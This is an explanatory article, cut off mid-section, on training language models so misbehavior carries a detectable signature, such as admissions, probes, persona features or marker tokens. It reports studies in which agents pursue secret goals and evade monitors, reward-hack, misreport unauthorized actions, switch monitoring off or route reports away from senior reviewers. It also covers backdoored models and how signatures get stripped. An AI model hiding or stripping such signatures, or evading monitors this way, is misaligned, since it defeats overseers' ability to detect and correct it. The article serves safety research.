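# Training AI models so that misbehavior comes with a detectable signature

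## What it means to tie misbehavior to a signature

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to be useful and avoid harm, but they cannot be sure that this training removes every harmful tendency. Some researchers therefore also train models so that misbehavior comes with an observable sign. The sign may be a special word in the output, an admission when someone asks, a pattern in the model's internal computations, or a drop in its abilities.

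Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested whether training a model to admit factual errors would also make it admit to hidden goals. In one task, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to book flights for conference visitors. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, also told it to book only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more, and to keep this secret. Ordinary GPT-4.1 denied having a hidden goal when questioned afterwards. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them the model gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it then correctly said whether its answer was true. None of these exchanges concerned airlines or secret goals. Across four tasks of this type, the retrained agent pursued its hidden goals about as successfully as before and evaded a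 monitoring model about as often, but it now admitted to a hidden goal in nearly every interrogation. When it had no hidden goal, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time.

Training a model to signal its misbehavior leaves the misbehavior itself alone, whereas prevention targets it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and an automatic score strengthens the ones that do well. The score was deliberately flawed. Many of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored answer A, and the model earned its reward by choosing that answer. Before this training, one copy of the model had learned to ignore such hints, and another had learned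 to acknowledge in its written reasoning that a hint had swayed its answer.

Both copies ended up following the hints more than 99% of the time, as did an untreated copy. On types of hint that the preparatory training had not covered, 99% of the first copy's responses were unacknowledged cheats, compared with 88% for the untreated copy and 6% for the copy that had learned to acknowledge hints. The flawed score rewarded following hints, so it worked directly against prevention, but it did not penalize acknowledging them. The result depends on the absence of that penalty, since penalties can teach a model to hide a signature.

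A third approach leaves the model as it is and has a separate system watch it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a stronger OpenAI model, o3-mini, to catch it cheating on coding tasks. Such a monitor depends on what the watched model reveals. Training a signature changes the watched model so that it reveals more, but a person or another system still has to look for the sign. Turpin and colleagues used another language model to recognize the acknowledgments.

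Models seldom signal their own misbehavior unprompted. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehavior to an AI or human reviewer. When left to decide for themselves whether to report, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it and none of the severe ones.

### Terms

A *disposition* is a model's tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations, whether or not it is doing so now. The difference between a disposition and an act matters when interpreting results. In Li and colleagues' experiment, agents completed their hidden goals in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but in almost all runs they admitted what they had been instructed to do, whether or not they had succeeded.

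A *signature* is any observable sign meant to accompany misbehavior, whether in the model's text, internal computations or performance. The *coupling* is the trained link that makes the signature appear when the misbehavior does. Developers can create a coupling by reinforcement learning or by *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialized set of examples. *Misalignment tokens*, a blog post by a self-described non-researcher, sketches a very simple reward scheme. The model gets +1 for a good response, 0 for a bad response that ends with a special tag, and −1 for a bad response without the tag. Good behavior still gets the highest score, but a model that is going to misbehave anyway scores higher if it tags its output.

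*Stripping* means removing the signature while the misbehavior stays. This failure matters most here because a developer who relies on the signature will take its absence as evidence that the model is behaving well.

A signature in a model's text is unreliable if the model misreports its actions. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that take an action without authorization and then ask for permission as if they had not yet taken it. If permission is refused, they report that they could not complete the task, although they already have. The paper instead examines the agent's *activations*, the vectors of numbers that each layer of a network computes while processing text. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is false. A probe on an ordinary model is only a separate monitor. Misbehavior is tied to a signature when developers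 also train the model so that misbehavior produces a pattern the probe can find.

### How much an alarm is worth

Two conditional probabilities describe the quality of a signature. P(signature | misbehavior) is the share of misbehavior that carries the sign; one minus this number is the *miss rate*. P(signature | no misbehavior) is the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cases in which the sign appears anyway. Neither tells an investigator how likely it is that a given alarm is real. That also depends on how common misbehavior is, through Bayes' rule, where p is the share of interactions with misbehavior:

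P(misbehavior | signature) = P(signature | misbehavior) × p ÷ (P(signature | misbehavior) × p + P(signature | no misbehavior) × (1 − p))

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 interactions and the signature appears in 80% of those cases. A million interactions contain 100 cases of misbehavior, of which 80 raise an alarm. The false-positive rate determines how many of the other 999,900 interactions, all harmless, also raise an alarm.

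| False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, reviewers would open about 126 cases for each real one. Even flagging all 100 real cases would raise the share of flagged cases that are real to only 1%. When misbehavior is rare, most of the gain comes from making the sign appear less often in harmless cases.

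Published experiments are usually too small to show whether a signature reaches the level this requires. Li and colleagues used 80 harmless transcripts, questioning each one repeatedly. To be 95% confident that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no false alarms. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* points out that test sets have the same limitation for misbehavior itself, because a feasible set is rarely large enough to contain the failures that will matter once a model is widely used.

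A high detection rate can also come from a model that shows the signature almost regardless of whether it misbehaved. Before reinforcement learning, the model that Turpin and colleagues had taught to acknowledge hints did so in 43% of the cases where an unfamiliar type of hint had swayed it, and in only 3% of the cases where the hint had made no difference. Reinforcement learning raised the first figure to 94%. But late in that training the model acknowledged hints almost every time, whether or not they had swayed it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on influenced and uninfluenced cases, fell to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. This did no harm in a setting where nearly every response was a cheat, but in ordinary use it would give reviewers more false alarms than they could handle.

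Missed detections also follow patterns. If every act of misbehavior had an independent 80% chance of raising an alarm, a model that misbehaved three times would escape notice less than 1% of the time, and one confirmed alarm could lead investigators to the other acts. But the reports that Golchin and Wetter collected were far from independent. Prompts that required or rewarded use of the reporting tool greatly increased the number of reports, but the additional reports were of minor cases, and severe misbehavior still went unreported. A good average detection rate can therefore hide a failure to detect severe misbehavior.

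### Who or what could remove the signature

Both probabilities can change after a developer has measured them. Optimization, meaning any process that tries variations and keeps those that score better, can produce misbehavior without the signature. This optimization can come from four sources.

Users of a hosted model can change only what they type. They see its replies, including any marker word the provider doesn't filter out, but not its activations, so they learn a probe's result only through its consequences, such as a blocked reply or a closed account. Their advantage is that they can use a program to try thousands of wordings, and anyone can copy one that works.

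Someone who can fine-tune the weights, the numbers that training sets, has far more power. With a downloaded model, this person can read every activation, alter every weight and delete any filter or probe that runs alongside the model. A company's fine-tuning service gives less access. Customers choose the training examples and see the resulting outputs, but the company keeps the weights. Still, Li and colleagues needed only 770 examples, sent through OpenAI's service, to add admissions to GPT-4.1. Experiments would be needed to show whether a similar number could remove them.

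A developer can remove a signature by accident. Developers have access to the detector and any secret it relies on, and their later training can change the whole model. Training for an unrelated skill may weaken the link between misbehavior and the signature. Penalizing responses that carry the signature is a more direct way to lose it, because this rewards the model for hiding misbehavior as much as for stopping it. Turpin and colleagues advise against training on a monitor's output for this reason.

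The last source is the model itself. It sees the text in its context and may have read descriptions of the signature during training. In ordinary use it cannot edit its weights or look up a probe's reading, but it controls its own words and actions, and during reinforcement learning these determine which behavior the score strengthens. Golchin and Wetter found some signs that models avoid scrutiny. When models could choose between an AI monitor and human reviewers labeled junior, senior and lead, they sent most reports to the AI or the junior reviewer and almost none to the lead. In another test, with one AI and one human monitor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs. That figure should be read with some caution, because the prompt rewarded the model for making any tool call, including one to switch monitoring off.

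### Signatures among plans for failed alignment

Alignment is the attempt to give a model goals and habits that match its developers' intentions. A small body of research considers what developers could still influence if alignment fails. *Project Ideas*, from the research organization Forethought, suggests studying how models generalize to find properties that are easy to influence. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers one candidate, a model's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of seizing all resources would turn down any offer of less than half of them, while a risk-averse one would accept less and so have less reason to rebel. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes channeling cheating into a mild desire to score well on the current task, which developers could satisfy by promising full marks.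 Redwood Research expects such a model to be more willing to admit its goals, but acknowledges that making score-seeking acceptable could lead to more cheating.

Such plans are useful only if a developer can change a misaligned model a little without being able to align it fully. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, a talk on experiments then awaiting publication, gave several reasons why this might be possible. If a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later, its good performance does not depend on which goal it is hiding, so training may be able to shift the details of that goal. The model's cooperative and uncooperative behavior probably share some internal machinery, so training on one can change the other. Pretense is also risky when researchers are looking for lies, so the model may misrepresent only some of its preferences and leave the rest open to correction.

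Stastny tested a version of this on three models with a planted backdoor. The models refused harmful requests, such as how to make bombs, unless the prompt contained a trigger phrase, in which case they gave useful answers. A second round of training, which never included the trigger, taught them to prefer refusals to useless answers and useless answers to useful ones. Ordinary safety training, which taught only the preference for refusing, barely changed their behavior when the trigger appeared. Training on the three-way ranking made their triggered answers much less useful, though some were still harmful. *Training with Honeypots* reports a similar effect for models under attack. After training on answers that look harmful but have little practical use, fewer attacks succeeded on average, and the attacks that did succeed produced less usable answers.

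Stastny's tentative explanation is that the backdoor determined whether the model would comply but not how good its answers would be. This is the main reason to think that a small added behavior may be easier to instill than good values. A tag or an admission likewise leaves the misbehavior and its payoff in place, so the training that produced the misbehavior need not discourage the tag or admission. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* offers some guesses about which traits would survive a failure of alignment. They include traits that a model learns before it can fake good behavior, that trainers can check consistently, or that concern things the model observes directly, such as particular sequences of tokens. A marker word fits that description well. Because a warning is useful whatever the model's goal, developers would also not have to decide which values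 they want a misaligned AI to have, a question Stastny reports being very uncertain about.

But the argument is weaker for signatures than for the quality of an answer. A model's hidden goal may not depend on how good its bomb-making advice is, but it depends heavily on avoiding a sign that gets the model shut down. Stastny expected that a model would become resistant to Plan B if someone alternated the backdoor training with the Plan B training many times. The experiments also used planted backdoors instead of goals that had arisen in training, and did not compare the method with standard techniques for removing backdoors. Such backdoors can be fragile. As a control, Stastny trained the models to refuse in German, which destroyed much of the backdoor when the refusals were a single stock sentence, apparently because training on improbable outputs has wide side effects. When the refusals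 were more natural, Plan B still had a lead, but a smaller one.

Forethought also warns that a model is most likely to lose values that training often rewards it for violating. The essay's example is honesty, which admissions depend on. Teaching models to obstruct or lie to malicious users, as Plan B in effect does with its useless answers, makes intended behavior harder to distinguish from real subversion, which could raise the false-positive rate of any signature based on deception. Forethought's broadest doubt is that developers who have tried and failed to align a model were probably wrong about how its values form, and so should be less confident that they can steer its other values.

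## Traits that fine-tuning changes together

Some signatures may exist without anyone having trained them. If learning one kind of misbehavior also changes how a model answers unrelated questions, a developer could look for those changed answers as a sign of the misbehavior. Fine-tuning often changes several traits together, but less reliably than early experiments suggested, and some common training methods change one trait without the others.

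The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with replies containing security holes that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The resulting model misbehaved far beyond programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. A follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on ordinary questions and 65% when the prompts evoked a coding task.

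Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so a model can learn to write insecure code without the wider change in character. Betley and colleagues suggested that the wider change depends on what the code implies about the assistant, since security holes suggest bad intentions only when the user didn't ask for them.

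Many kinds of bad training data besides insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did, while correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona", a visible sign of misalignment that nobody had trained it to give.

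Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Edward Turner and colleagues that found the same effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. In those experiments, models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time. Some of the experiments trained only a minimal add-on to a single matrix of weights.

Broadly misaligned answers are a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model also began to give some misaligned answers. A tester who saw these answers might search the training data for something harmful and find nothing.

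### What misaligned models share inside

Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's activations. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many correspond to a recognizable theme. The researchers ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and picked the 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity rose most. They then steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten of these features made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

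The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named the toxic persona feature, responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so strengthening the villain character makes the fine-tuning examples easier to predict. This also strengthens the villain's other habits.

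The toxic persona feature was a more sensitive warning sign than the model's answers. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5% bad data. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model gave no misaligned answers on the main test.

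Across the main set of fine-tuned models, the change in this one feature separated the aligned from the misaligned without error. The method partly guaranteed this result, because the researchers had ranked the features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models. They also knew which misbehavior they were looking for, and they compared each model with its state just before a brief fine-tuning. A developer may not have such a clean comparison after months of varied training.

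Other groups have found shared directions without using a sparse autoencoder. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of the open model Qwen 2.5 32B, one on insecure code and the others on bad advice about finance, medicine, extreme sports, law or security. They found a direction for each copy by subtracting its average activations during harmless answers from its average during harmful ones. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarities were 0.65 to 0.81 among the finance, medicine and sports directions, and 0.70 to 0.72 between the medicine direction and those for law and security. A probe trained on any one copy detected harmful answers in every other copy better than chance. Some similarity is expected, since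 all six copies began as the same model and answered the same questions.

The shared structure seems to exist before any harmful training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in a model with its safety training intact, one of the main directions for insecure code closely matches the main direction for toxic text. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compares directions for seven traits in several model families. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and willingness to accept correction tend to point the same way, and away from those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern is weakest in Qwen and strongest in Google's Gemma.

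### Models' ratings of their own harmfulness

A model's description of itself would be an easier sign to get, since anyone can ask for it. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such descriptions change with a model's behavior as it gets worse and then better. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then fine-tuned the misaligned models again on correct versions of the same material. None of the training data included questions about the models themselves.

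At each stage the researchers collected ten responses to each of 320 provocative prompts and scored the most harmful response to each prompt. They also had the models choose between harmful and harmless options in hypothetical scenarios, and rate their own harmfulness in four formats. In one indirect format, the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives averages over the three model sizes.

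| Measure | After wrong trivia | After correct trivia | After insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful choices in scenarios | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before fine-tuning, the models' average harmfulness was 0.07. Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between self-rating and measured harmfulness was 0.79, where 1 would mean both ranked the versions identically. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it.

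But the trivia models' self-ratings improved more than their behavior did. After corrective training, they rated themselves nearly harmless, at 0.14, while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. The two smaller models account for most of this gap, since the full-size model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The smallest model trained on code became slightly more harmful during corrective training, going from 0.21 to 0.23. Ordinary corrective training thus unintentionally removed most of the signature.

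Weckauff and colleagues found a larger failure when they showed each of their six Qwen models a description of an aligned AI and one of a misaligned AI, and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of runs. The models trained on insecure code and on bad legal and security advice chose the aligned AI every time. Yet when given ten tries at each question, the legal and security models answered more than 90% of the questions harmfully at least once. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its own highly harmful answers beside a harmless alternative, it picked the harmful one as its own only 14% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

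Inside each Qwen model, the direction for harmful answers was nearly at right angles to the direction for rating itself as misaligned. Fine-tuning can apparently change one trait without the other, and it is not known which property of a dataset determines whether they change together. An accurate self-rating need not come from introspection. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character will call itself malicious because the character would. If self-ratings are used as an alarm, their source matters less than whether they reliably accompany misbehavior, and they would not if the character lies about itself.

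A much smaller audit, a course project on Llama 3 8B, questioned models at length to get more out of their self-descriptions. Each chain began with a question such as what kind of AI the model was, followed by six challenges to its answers. Models trained on more insecure code tended to describe themselves more assertively. Their code did not become steadily more or less harmful, partly because the original model already wrote insecure code, so the project could not establish that self-description changes before behavior does. The project also trained a model to write insecure code while giving safe-sounding answers about itself. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated this model's first answers less evasive than those of a harmless control, but its answers to the fourth and fifth questions much more evasive. This is only a hint, since the project used one base model and four test questions, but both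 it and the Qwen results suggest that a model's self-reports can easily be made to differ from its behavior when it has not been trained to report on itself. Explicitly training models to admit misbehavior, as Li and colleagues tried, aims to tie self-reports more closely to behavior.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can link traits that are unrelated in meaning. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through lists of numbers. They had a "teacher" model that loved owls continue number sequences, removed everything but the numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the result, after which the student also preferred owls. They called this *subliminal learning* and found it mainly when teacher and student started out as the same model. Their mathematical explanation was that, under suitable conditions, if the two models begin with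 the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs on any data moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the change in the teacher's weights.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the activations. They measured how an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations on average, and found that fine-tuning on the numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of its new preference. According to Blank and colleagues, the direction has a semantic effect, love of the animal, and also affects number choice in ways specific to the model.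 Fine-tuning a student of the same model on the numbers can therefore recover the direction. The same numbers don't lead to a useful direction in a different model. Steering the OLMo model toward a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that teacher and student must share their initialization, the random weights a network has before any training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this with families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. It checked whether each student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favorite animal, and measured how much more likely it was to do so than its own matched control. The results for the Pythia family were as follows.

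| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared initialization is therefore not necessary, but in Pythia the transfer is far weaker without it. Training data also matters, since in the OLMo family transfer was somewhat stronger between models that shared their training text but not their initial weights than between models that shared only their initial weights.

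The effect also depends on details of fine-tuning. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In one of their experiments, a student's answers named wolves 50% of the time when the system prompt matched the one used in training and 13% when the system prompt was empty, compared with 9% before training. Transfer vanished when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues later obtained it by training all the weights of a smaller model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a related trait sometimes grows more than the teacher's own.

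This kind of entanglement depends heavily on a particular network's history, so if a meaningless quirk accompanied misbehavior in one model, there would be little reason to expect the same quirk in another. The persona bundle, however, appears in GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama, which have separate origins. This is probably because all three learned from human writing, in which people who do one bad thing often do others. The persona bundle is therefore the better candidate for a natural signature, but developers can separate its traits with a single sentence.

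### Taking the bundle apart

*Inoculation prompting* is a method for fine-tuning on data with an unwanted trait. The developer adds an instruction asking for that trait to the training examples, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated it on math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

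They then applied the method to emergent misalignment, using the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Broad misalignment fell sharply in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or the unpopular tastes. But the inoculated models kept the narrow habits they had learned, and the one trained on insecure code still wrote it without being told to. This is a problem for a developer who relies on strange answers to reveal bad code, because the misbehavior remains and its natural sign is mostly gone.

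Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to how well the model already predicts the training examples. Fine-tuning changes a model more when its predictions are worse. If an instruction already makes malicious output likely, the examples are less surprising to the model, so training on them does less to change how it behaves without the instruction. Two of their findings support this explanation. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention flawed code had no protective effect. Another instruction, which would elicit a trait only if the model knew a certain invented fact, had a protective effect after the researchers taught the model that fact but not before.

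Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. In four settings, the instructions that most strongly elicited a bad behavior from the original model also tended to be best at preventing it from learning that behavior, though the correlation was noisy. They also note that the developer must know the unwanted behavior in advance, that longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and that some inoculated models complied more readily with harmful requests.

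### Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts

Later experiments showed that inoculation and other remedies often confine misalignment to certain contexts instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers added a system prompt telling the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%. With the same prompt, the rate was 22% for a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code.

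The cue can also be a topic. Another version of GPT-4o was trained on recipes, and only those involving fish, 20% of the total, contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) remarks that when all the training examples are alike, the model can't learn from them where the bad behavior should stop. This may explain the result, since the harmless recipes could have taught the model to limit its misbehavior to topics related to fish.

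Inoculation creates similar boundaries in places that are hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction about a malicious assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under the harmless prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model. They also gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. Even GPT-4.1 models trained on the 2025 control dataset, which contains legitimate requests for insecure code, gave 7.1% misaligned answers when the questions resembled those requests, though GPT-4o models gave hardly any.

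These results qualify a more hopeful earlier finding by Wang and colleagues, that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers in a model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the model repaired with it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the repair with 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions almost disappeared, but under the Python prompt 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

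All of these models came from small experiments with deliberately bad data. The closest evidence from realistic training is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning became broadly misaligned. Safety training on conversations then removed the misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of the model as an agent. Inoculation reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues found that less misalignment remains after inoculation when the model learns from its own outputs or from written reasoning, as it does in Anthropic's training.

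A developer has good reason to accept this tradeoff, because a model that only cheats is safer than one that cheats and also wishes people harm, but strange answers elsewhere then no longer reveal the cheating. Pretraining links different kinds of misbehavior, but the strength of each link depends on the fine-tuning data, the starting model and the wording of the prompt, and safety training can weaken it. Developers who want misbehavior to come with a signature therefore need to train that link directly, with examples covering the contexts in which the misbehavior occurs. They also need to test the link with prompts that resemble whatever might have taught the misbehavior, since many of the models that Dubiński and colleagues built would have passed a test made up of generic questions.

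## Marker tokens that appear in the model's output

The simplest approach is to train the model to output a fixed marker when it misbehaves. Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers can reserve a token that never occurs in ordinary text, so a text search finds it whenever the model produces it. The blog proposal for a misalignment token uses such a marker and gives a reward of +1 for an aligned answer, 0 for a misaligned answer with the token and −1 for a misaligned answer without it.

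### When tagging pays

These rewards assume a grader that always recognizes misalignment, and real graders miss some of it. Suppose the grader catches an untagged misaligned answer with probability p, and otherwise mistakes it for a good answer and awards +1. The untagged answer then earns, on average:

p × (−1) + (1 − p) × (+1) = 1 − 2p

A tagged answer always gets a reward of 0, so tagging a misaligned answer gives a higher average reward only when p, the probability that the grader catches it, is greater than one half. If the grader catches 30% of misaligned answers, an untagged one gets an average reward of 0.4, and reinforcement learning will train the model to omit the tag.

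With a harsher penalty, the grader can catch fewer misaligned answers and still make tagging them the model's better choice. If the grader catches an untagged misaligned answer with probability p, and the model then loses c points, such answers earn 1 − p(1 + c) on average, and the model does better by tagging them when p is greater than 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 9, the grader only needs to catch more than one in ten. But graders also mark some good answers as misaligned. If they do so with probability q, an untagged good answer earns 1 − q(1 + c) on average. If every tagged answer earns 0, the model does better by tagging its good answers too once q exceeds 1/(1 + c). The developer therefore has to choose a penalty that puts 1/(1 + c) between q and p. For a grader that catches 30% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, any penalty between about 2.4 and 49 works.

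The harder problem is that p varies with the kind of misbehavior. If the same grader catches only 1% of deliberately planted software flaws, no penalty can make the model tag those flaws without also making it tag its good answers. The incentive to tag is weakest for the misbehavior that is hardest to detect, where a tag would be most useful. The model would tag those cases only if it generalized the habit from misbehavior that is easier to detect.

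Reinforcement learning also strengthens only what a model already does occasionally, and no model spontaneously writes a token it has never seen. The proposal is therefore to begin by collecting misaligned answers from an existing model, adding the tag to each one, and fine-tuning the model on the result.

### Labels learned during pretraining

Researchers had earlier trained models on labeled bad text as a way to steer them. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used automatic classifiers to score every sentence or line of code in the training text, and put a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model learned to predict these labels along with the text. When the researchers later used the model, they started it off with the "good" token. They wanted the model to learn from bad text without imitating it.

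The experiments used small models with 124 million weights and covered offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python. Labeling cut the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Introducing the labels late worked less well. On personal information, the average score (lower is better) was 0.0013 for a model that had the labels throughout training and 0.0018 for one that had them only in the second half.

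*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the researchers set the probability of the "bad" token to zero, so the model could not write it and nobody reading the output would have seen a warning. The label's position also matters, because a label before a sentence influences what the model writes next, whereas the proposed misalignment token comes at the end, as an assessment of text already written.

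Developers can still use a blocked label as a warning. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about Korbak and colleagues' work, suggests labeling deceitful text in the same way and checking, at each token, how probable the "deceit" label was before the block. Its author argues that the labeling is feasible because the classifier would only have to recognize deceit by people who were not trying to fool it. But the model would inherit the classifier's mistakes, and the author expects that skilled attackers could get around the label and a superintelligent AI could invent kinds of misbehavior that have no label.

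Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, similarly used a label's probability, but to steer the model rather than to alert anyone. They scattered a warning token only through harmful passages in the training text, at about 5% of positions. When their 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several possible continuations at each step, discarded the half most likely to lead to the warning token, and kept the most probable of the rest.

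Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on school math problems, since even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training. Afterwards, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with about 30% for a model first trained with the warning token during fine-tuning. The timing of the token may not explain the whole gap, because the 8% matches the result for the full set of changes to the pretraining data, which also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Without the token, those additions reduced the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

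In a follow-up experiment, some of the same researchers introduced the changes at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60% (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*). The search procedure that avoids the warning token worked best when the token was present from the start. Early introduction also made it easier for a probe to separate harmful from safe text. With ordinary text generation, however, the models were often safest when the changes began later. Developers who want a dependable signature may therefore need a different schedule from those who only want fewer harmful answers.

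Both experiments measured how often harmful requests succeeded. That rate depends on the search procedure and the other training as well as on how reliably the token accompanies harmful text, so neither experiment gives a miss rate for the token.

### A flag inside harmful answers

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, built something much closer to the misalignment token. They took three small open chat models, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5, and trained each to produce a reserved "red flag" token within harmful answers. The training minimizes a weighted sum of three terms:

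L = w₁ L(flag) + w₂ D(after flag) + w₃ D(harmless)

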